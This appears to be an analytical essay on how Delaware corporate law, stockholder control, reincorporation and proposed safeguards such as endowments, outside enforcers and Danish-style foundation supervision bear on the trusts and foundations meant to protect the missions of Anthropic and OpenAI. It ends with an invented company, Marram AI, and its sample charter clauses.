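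At Anthropic, the test could apply to a nominating committee that kept rejecting the trust's candidates for the fourth seat. A judge would start from the charter, which allows the committee to refuse. But since *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), Delaware courts have been willing to block acts that are lawful but inequitable. A committee that rejected one candidate over a conflict of interest would be unlikely to lose. If it rejected five well-qualified people in a year while the seat stood empty, it would have difficulty showing a threat that justified the rejections. A judge might still decide that the trust had accepted the committee's veto and was bound by it.

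Bylaws can also obstruct elections. Many companies have "advance notice" bylaws, which require stockholders to announce their board candidates early and provide information about them. In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce such bylaws because the board had adopted them for an improper purpose during an election fight. An elector would have a good case against a board that suddenly demanded a hundred-page questionnaire from every mission candidate.

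But it should not wait to make that case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* argues that the 2026 ruling makes the outcome of such challenges uncertain, because a company can use delay as a defence if the bylaw is voidable rather than void. Trustees who wait to challenge a doubtful bylaw until it affects them, perhaps years later, could by then have lost the right to do so.

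### Controlling stockholders

The *Coster* test applies to directors. Stockholders can usually vote in their own interest, and Anthropic's founders could use Founder LLC's 50.1% of the ordinary vote to act as stockholders instead of through the board. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), the Court of Chancery limited how a controlling stockholder may use such votes.

Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown, a retailer whose independent directors planned to liquidate one of its two businesses. Lampert believed this would waste a great deal of money, so he used his votes to remove two directors and change the bylaws to make a liquidation much harder to approve. The court held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. It also examined whether Lampert had good grounds for intervening and used reasonable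 means. The court found that he met this standard because he honestly and reasonably believed the plan would destroy value. But it held him liable for later buying out the minority at an unfair price.

Lampert's partial victory is discouraging for a mission elector. If Anthropic's founders passed a bylaw that disqualified the trust's most experienced directors, they would say they sincerely believed those directors were endangering the company. Many investors might agree, and the share price might rise. The trust could not show a financial loss of its own. It could argue that weakening the mission's protection harms a public benefit corporation even when its stockholders profit, but no court has tested that argument. The trust would have a much simpler case if the charter gave it a class vote and the founders ignored that vote.

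Delaware made it harder to sue controllers in March 2025, after several companies had left the state or threatened to. Under the amended section 144, a controller who receives a benefit that other stockholders do not share can usually defeat a claim of unfairness if the transaction was approved by either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders. The controller needs both approvals only when taking the company private. Controllers also no longer owe damages for mere carelessness, so the part of the *Sears Hometown* rule about gross negligence now has less force. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments, rejecting the argument that they took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers.

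These rules suit ordinary investors better than a mission elector. If Anthropic's founders wanted to weaken the trust, approval from disinterested stockholders would protect them from a lawsuit. Most of those stockholders would have bought their shares to make money and might be glad to see the trust lose power. However, an amendment that required the trust's consent through a class vote would still be invalid without it, even if every investor voted in favour.

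The 2025 amendments also treat anyone who can choose a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder. OpenAI's foundation clearly fits that definition, so minority investors could challenge a deal it made with the company on terms that favoured the foundation. Anthropic's trust is a less clear case, because it needs the nominating committee's consent to fill its fourth seat.

### Moving the company to another state

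A company can avoid much of this case law by converting into a corporation of another state. In 2023 the travel website TripAdvisor and its parent company, both controlled by Greg Maffei, decided to reincorporate in Nevada, where directors and controlling stockholders are harder to sue. Most of the minority stockholders who voted opposed the move, but Maffei's votes were enough to approve it. Some minority stockholders sued, arguing that Maffei and the directors were giving themselves a benefit that other stockholders would not share.

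The Court of Chancery allowed the suit to proceed, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). It held that protection against lawsuits nobody had yet brought or threatened was too speculative to count as a special benefit. The court deferred to the directors' judgement because they had acted on a "clear day". The result could be different when a dispute already exists. If Anthropic's founders started a move to Nevada a week after the trustees sued them, a judge could reasonably suspect that they wanted to escape the lawsuit.

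A company that converts to a corporation of another state keeps its business and contracts but gets a new charter, and the new state's law governs its directors. Judges there need not follow *Coster* or *Sears Hometown*. Nevada, for example, generally holds directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. An elector would therefore lose much of its protection against unfair conduct, and it could also lose its seats if the new charter left them out.

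Moving to Nevada might improve one protection, because the state's stricter rule on ending benefit status would let a trust with its own class of stock veto the change. This would help only if the company was still a benefit corporation when it moved.

By default, a Delaware company needs only its board and a majority of its voting stock to approve a conversion. In 2024, a stockholder of the advertising technology company Trade Desk tried to stop its move to Nevada. The company's charter required a higher vote to change certain articles, and the stockholder argued that the conversion needed that vote too because it would replace those articles. According to the Court of Chancery's opinion, the company relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, as Warner had 35 years earlier, and the court agreed with the company.

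A class vote that covers only charter amendments would therefore probably not stop a relocation. OpenAI's veto extends to charter changes made by merger "or otherwise", which should include a conversion that reduced Class N's rights. The veto would less clearly cover a conversion that copied those rights word for word into a Nevada charter, because Nevada's weaker law would affect all stockholders and would not disproportionately affect Class N. But the foundation could replace any directors of the Group who proposed a move it disliked. Delaware's attorney general would also keep authority over the foundation, which is a Delaware nonprofit, wherever the Group went.

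Anthropic's trust would have less control over a move. Unless the charter gives the Class T share a vote on conversions, the decision would probably depend on the fourth director, as it would for a merger.

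## Further protections that have been proposed, and what they would cost

Delaware judges mostly enforce what a charter spells out, so a mission elector depends heavily on what the charter's drafters thought to include. Critics, campaigners and legal scholars have proposed protections that Anthropic and OpenAI have not adopted, or have adopted only in part. Most would cost the companies little money. The more serious drawback is that a better-protected elector is harder to remove when it makes mistakes.

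### Publishing the agreements

Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement and the distribution of its voting stock would show who can replace the trustees and how many votes that takes. Stein-Perlman criticised their secrecy. Fried and Reiter read Anthropic's charters and spoke to people familiar with its history, but still could not work out how much power an unpublished investors' agreement took away from the trust's directors. In 2026, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

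Anthropic's listing documents have since disclosed the founders' shareholdings, but the trust agreement was still private in early October. Publishing it would let journalists, regulators and small stockholders notice when a group was getting close to the votes needed to override the trustees, though it would not prevent the override. The company might object that publication would also show a hostile bidder how many votes to buy. But secrecy mainly keeps this information from the public, since a bidder rich enough to buy Anthropic could probably find it out anyway.

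### Filling seats and keeping the majority

Drafters could turn the emergency list of candidates suggested in the online debate about Anthropic's trust into a rule with a deadline. If the elector left a seat empty for 60 days, the remaining directors it had elected would have to choose somebody from the list, and the elector could replace that person later. The choice should stay with the elector's side because ordinary stockholders, if they could fill an overdue seat, would gain from every delay and might try to cause one.

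OpenAI's experience suggests that deadlines help. Its foundation announced Christiano's appointment about a month before the states' one-year deadline, whereas Anthropic's trust, which had no deadline, left a seat empty for more than four months. But an elector in a hurry may choose badly. Candidates on the list would also have to avoid conflicts of interest for a job they might never get.

Another proposal, which Anthropic has partly adopted, is to guarantee the trust a majority however large the board grows. According to Fried and Reiter, the charter in force in early 2026 required the trust's consent for any change in the board's size, except an increase in which the trust elected at least half of the new directors. If the trust started with four of seven seats, it would have at least five of nine or six of eleven. But since the listing, the trust has needed a company committee's consent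 to fill one of its seats. Removing that requirement would help the trust more than any rule about board size.

Drafters could also guarantee the elector a majority of votes instead of seats, by giving its directors enough extra votes that together they always cast one more than all the other directors combined. This would protect the elector's majority when seats are left empty as well as when new ones are added. But it could also leave a single remaining mission director in control of the company, which few investors would tolerate for long.

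### Independent money, staff and lawyers

While OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to ensure that the nonprofit's board had the independence, resources and information to do its job. The foundation later obtained a contractual right to staff and resources, but the company it supervises provides them. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic's trust also receives a modest sum from the company for its expenses.

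An endowment would end this dependence. If Anthropic made a single gift of $250 million to the trust, to hold in a diversified fund, spending 4% a year would provide $10 million for a small technical staff and a law firm that did no work for the company. Reuters Breakingviews' *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026) put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion shortly before the listing, so the gift would have cost stockholders less than 0.02% of the company's value. The fund should not hold Anthropic shares, because they would give the trust a financial interest in the share price.

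An elector with its own staff and lawyers could check what executives told it and get honest advice about suing the company. Both would make capture and neglect less likely. But a permanent staff may look for reasons to intervene, and would be another possible source of leaks of the company's secrets.

### An outsider with the right to sue

Not For Private Gain proposed two ways for the attorneys general to make the mission enforceable. One was to let the nonprofit dismiss the company's directors and executives, with safeguards against later amendment or dilution. OpenAI adopted this for directors, but the foundation can dismiss executives only through the directors it appoints. The alternative was to write into the company's charter an enforcement regime at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's own oversight. The coalition pointed out that as of May 2025, more than ten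 years after Delaware created the PBC form, there was no reported case of a stockholder enforcing a company's public benefit.

OpenAI's commitments to the two states partly fill this gap. Stockholder groups can already sue Anthropic's trustees, and Anthropic could give the same right to a university, a charity or a public official. That party could then go to court if trustees left seats empty or took money from the company.

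The difficulty is deciding what the enforcer may sue about. An enforcer who could challenge any decision as unsafe might sue for publicity, and an elected official might sue a company because he disliked its politics. Limiting the right to sue to breaches of the election rules would avoid most of this, but it would leave no remedy against trustees who followed every rule and still chose weak directors.

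### Separate boards and compulsory safety committees

If nobody sat on both of OpenAI's boards, the foundation could replace the company's directors without anyone voting on their own removal. Separate boards would know less about each other's work, but the company could reduce that problem by letting more foundation directors attend its board meetings without a vote, as Kolter and Christiano already do.

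In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg argue that legal tests of board independence should focus less on a nonprofit's founders and donors and more on people with a financial interest in the company it controls. At OpenAI, this test might miss a director who is chief executive of a customer but owns no OpenAI shares, so a useful rule would have to cover customers and suppliers too. Eldar and Ørberg accept that independence may still not be enough. In 2023, Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's directors without having a board seat.

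Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Its members would be three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. They would review the company's safeguards, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. The committee would be modeled on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. The rule would also cover companies that have no mission elector, and it would put AI safety experts on Anthropic's board, which critics say lacks them.

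Fan and Nguyen's proposal for a committee of experts protects against neglect better than against a hostile majority. It gives the committee no explicit power to halt a release, and whoever elects the board could replace experts who object with more accommodating ones. They concede that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models. Finding the experts may be harder than paying them, since many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them.

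### Foundation ownership in Denmark

For generations, many successful Danish companies have had a permanent body that elects directors. These companies belong to enterprise foundations, which are nonprofits that the law expressly allows to control a business and that a public authority supervises. The brewer Carlsberg has had such a foundation since 1876. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors at the drug company Novo Nordisk, which also has public investors in Denmark and the United States.

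An enterprise foundation has no owners, so a public authority supervises its board. Danish law requires at least a third of the board to be independent of the founder and the founder's family, according to Eldar and Ørberg. Supervisors in Denmark and most of Europe can demand information, investigate a foundation, and replace board members who disregard its purpose. The supervisors cannot overturn the business decisions of the company the foundation controls. Danish donors can also sue a foundation that fails to fulfil its purpose, though most would complain to the authority instead to avoid the legal costs.

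A supervisor with these powers could have asked Anthropic's trustees why they left seats empty, and eventually replaced the trustees, but it could not have decided whether Anthropic should release a model. That limit would address much of the worry about officials meddling in AI companies.

Carlsberg's arrangement has lasted 150 years. In the United States, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey has lasted more than a century and has about $23 billion in assets, according to HistPhil (2025), a site on the history of philanthropy. But these are famous survivors, so they are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* cautions that even the Danish foundations' stability hides tensions and depends on continual renewal.

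Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found strong performance among Danish foundation-owned companies, as Eldar and Ørberg report. In theory such companies should perform badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich from their success and no takeover bidder can threaten complacent managers. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* argues that good stock market results would be especially persuasive, because these companies may not be trying to maximise shareholder value. The record may still overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, since many of the companies have famous brands or valuable patents.

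Fried and Reiter doubt that this experience should reassure investors in OpenAI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work. It needs dividends to do most of this, so it wants nearly the same thing as other investors. Hershey's trust, which supports a school, is in the same position. An AI company's elector, however, may have to give up profits altogether.

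Eldar and Ørberg likewise find European law better suited to companies that earn money for charity than to companies whose business is itself the mission. They think OpenAI moved towards the first type in 2025, when its foundation received a large shareholding and new charitable goals. If they are right, the Danish record suggests that OpenAI's foundation could control a profitable company for a very long time. That record gives little reason to expect the foundation to sacrifice profit for safety.

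Foundations can also be reluctant to issue shares that would dilute their control, which makes it harder to raise capital. This is a bigger problem for a company that has to pay for data centres than for a brewer. Special voting stock like OpenAI's Class N avoids the problem by separating control from the size of the shareholding.

The supervisor is therefore the part of the Danish system most worth copying. An anthropologist who grew up in Hershey concluded in HistPhil that charitable control of a company serves the public only under relentless outside scrutiny. For missions such as safe AI, whose benefits are hard to measure or certify, Eldar and Ørberg see no alternative to strong public supervision. Sanders, Thomsen and Ørberg (2026) have offered European legislators a model law on enterprise foundations. Comparable supervision in the United States would need a new authority or much better-staffed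 attorneys general, funded by taxpayers or the companies.

### Clauses for an invented company

Marram AI is an invented Delaware PBC with nine directors. A trust with five trustees holds its only mission share and elects five of the directors, and ordinary stockholders elect the other four. In plain words, its charter and trust agreement provide that:

1. The trust elects a majority of the board, whatever its size. Its directors together cast one more vote than all the others combined, even when some of their seats are empty. The board cannot meet without at least one of them.
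2. Only the trust can set qualifications for its directors or remove them without cause.
3. The company needs the trust's written consent to merge for any kind of payment, move to another state, sell most of its assets, give up PBC status, issue another mission share or change these clauses by any means. Four of the five trustees must agree.
4. If the trust leaves a board seat empty for 60 days, its remaining directors fill the seat from a list that the trust publishes each year. If none remains, a court chooses from the list.
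5. Trustees serve a single five-year term, and one term ends each year. The trustees fill three of the five places themselves, and a panel of retired judges fills the other two.
6. An endowment pays the trustees, their staff and their lawyers. Trustees may not own shares in the company, or take work or money from it until three years after they leave.
7. A named university can sue to enforce these clauses but not to challenge business decisions. A court can replace trustees who break them.
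8. Every ten years, the ordinary stockholders vote on the arrangement. It ends only if 75% of their votes oppose it twice, a year apart.

Suppose a rival offers $400 billion in cash for Marram, which has a market value of $300 billion. Holders of 80% of the ordinary shares want to accept, and two of the trust's directors have just resigned over the dispute. With one vote per director, the four ordinary directors would outvote the trust's remaining three, and the merger could cancel the trust's share for a dollar. Clause 1 gives those three directors a total of five votes against the ordinary directors' four, so they can reject the offer.

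If one of the three changes sides, the board can approve the merger, but clause 3 still requires the consent of four trustees, even for a cash merger.

The rival could instead buy shares directly from stockholders. With 80% of the shares, it could elect all four ordinary directors, but the trust would still control the board and could veto a second merger to force out the remaining stockholders. Few bidders would pay $400 billion on those terms, so the clauses would probably prevent the takeover and cost the stockholders a $100 billion gain that they wanted.

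The rival can still offer jobs to Marram's engineers, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in 2023, and no charter can make them stay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats this as the main weakness of the existing structures. It argues that these structures restrain stockholders, but that much of the pressure for profit comes from employees paid in shares and from the large technology companies that supply an AI company's resources.

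A slow capture of the trustees is harder to stop. Marram's chief executive, wanting a more obliging trust, could befriend the trustees and suggest a successor whenever a term ends. The trustees fill three places themselves, in the first, third and fifth years. If they accept her suggestion each time, she has a friendly majority by the fifth year. At a trust with one-year terms, like Anthropic's, that majority could drop the remaining dissenters within a year. At Marram, the two trustees whom the judges chose would still serve out their terms, see the same documents as the others and be able to tell the university if a colleague takes money from the company.

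The trustees friendly to the chief executive would still have a majority, so they could elect five undemanding directors. This wouldn't violate any clause, so the university would have no grounds to sue. Giving up the trust's rights takes four trustees, which the majority doesn't have, so better trustees could in principle repair the damage later. But the majority also chooses its own successors, so the repair might take decades. Letting the judges fill a third seat on the trust would hinder this chief executive, but it would also give the next one a reason to befriend the judges.

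### The case against stronger protection

Fried and Reiter call mission electors "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. Most critics fear that these electors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much and harm both their own cause and the investors.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors announced a boycott while Unilever owned the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the following months. That is at least sixty times what Unilever had paid for the ice cream company, though other events also moved its share price. The boycott also failed, because Unilever gave the Israeli business permanent rights to sell the ice cream. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and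 he returned to his job.

The same history can also support the case for stronger protection. Unilever could defeat Ben & Jerry's directors partly because their contract was weak. OpenAI's directors acted on claims they had not checked, and a staff of their own might have checked them. With better support, either board might have succeeded or avoided the confrontation. But it might also have done more damage, and two companies are too few to show whether stronger protection would help.

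Electors can also be wrong about what their mission requires, and stronger protection lets a mistaken or captured elector stay in charge longer. Reuters Breakingviews observed that deciding what is good for humanity rests largely with Anthropic's founders, who are as fallible as anyone else. Trustees are equally fallible. Fried told Gioino that a structure has to work for decades, under successors nobody can foresee.

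Fried thinks the stockholder failsafe made Anthropic's original design workable, because trustees who can lose their power will not go too far. He and Reiter expect that investors would leave the trustees alone if humanity were really in danger. This seems optimistic, because in the cases that matter most, people will disagree about whether the danger is real, and investors with billions at stake will find it easier to believe that it isn't. Since the listing, the power to override the trustees also appears to belong to the founders and employees, which reassures outside investors less than Fried had in mind.

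Stronger protection could also lead fewer companies to adopt the structure. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose electors whom investors cannot remove, and Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati did not adopt a comparable structure at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Extra approvals also slow down a fast-moving business. If only one or two AI companies have electors, their rivals can take up any profitable project those electors stop. One company's charter cannot prevent this, but a law that bound every company would.

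### Sunset dates, renewal votes and replaceable trustees

Morley and colleagues described Anthropic's trust as a "modest experiment", and people running an experiment need some way to correct or end it. A sunset date ends an arrangement at a fixed time unless somebody renews it, whereas a renewal vote like Marram's keeps it unless enough people object. The difference matters most when voters deadlock, because the trust would then end under a sunset date but continue at Marram.

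Under either method, investors who dislike a decision in the eighth year may wait for the vote in the tenth, and trustees who want to be renewed may go easy on investors in the ninth. Letting the trustees decide would remove that pressure, but they would probably renew themselves. Marram's second vote gives stockholders a year to reconsider, and a bidder hoping to profit from the trust's end would have to keep the offer open that whole year.

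A fixed ten-year limit could also remove the trust just when it is most useful, if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. By contrast, Anthropic's original failsafe became harder to use over time.

Replacing bad trustees is often a better remedy than ending the trust. A court or a Danish-style supervisor could dismiss trustees who ignored their purpose and leave the special share and its board seats in place. This would make trustees accountable without giving the power to correct them to people who profit from using it. Investors would gain less from this, because they might get better trustees but still have no control. Once the company is listed, though, they can sell their shares whenever they like. They usually cannot before then, so a stockholder override is easier to justify while the company is private.
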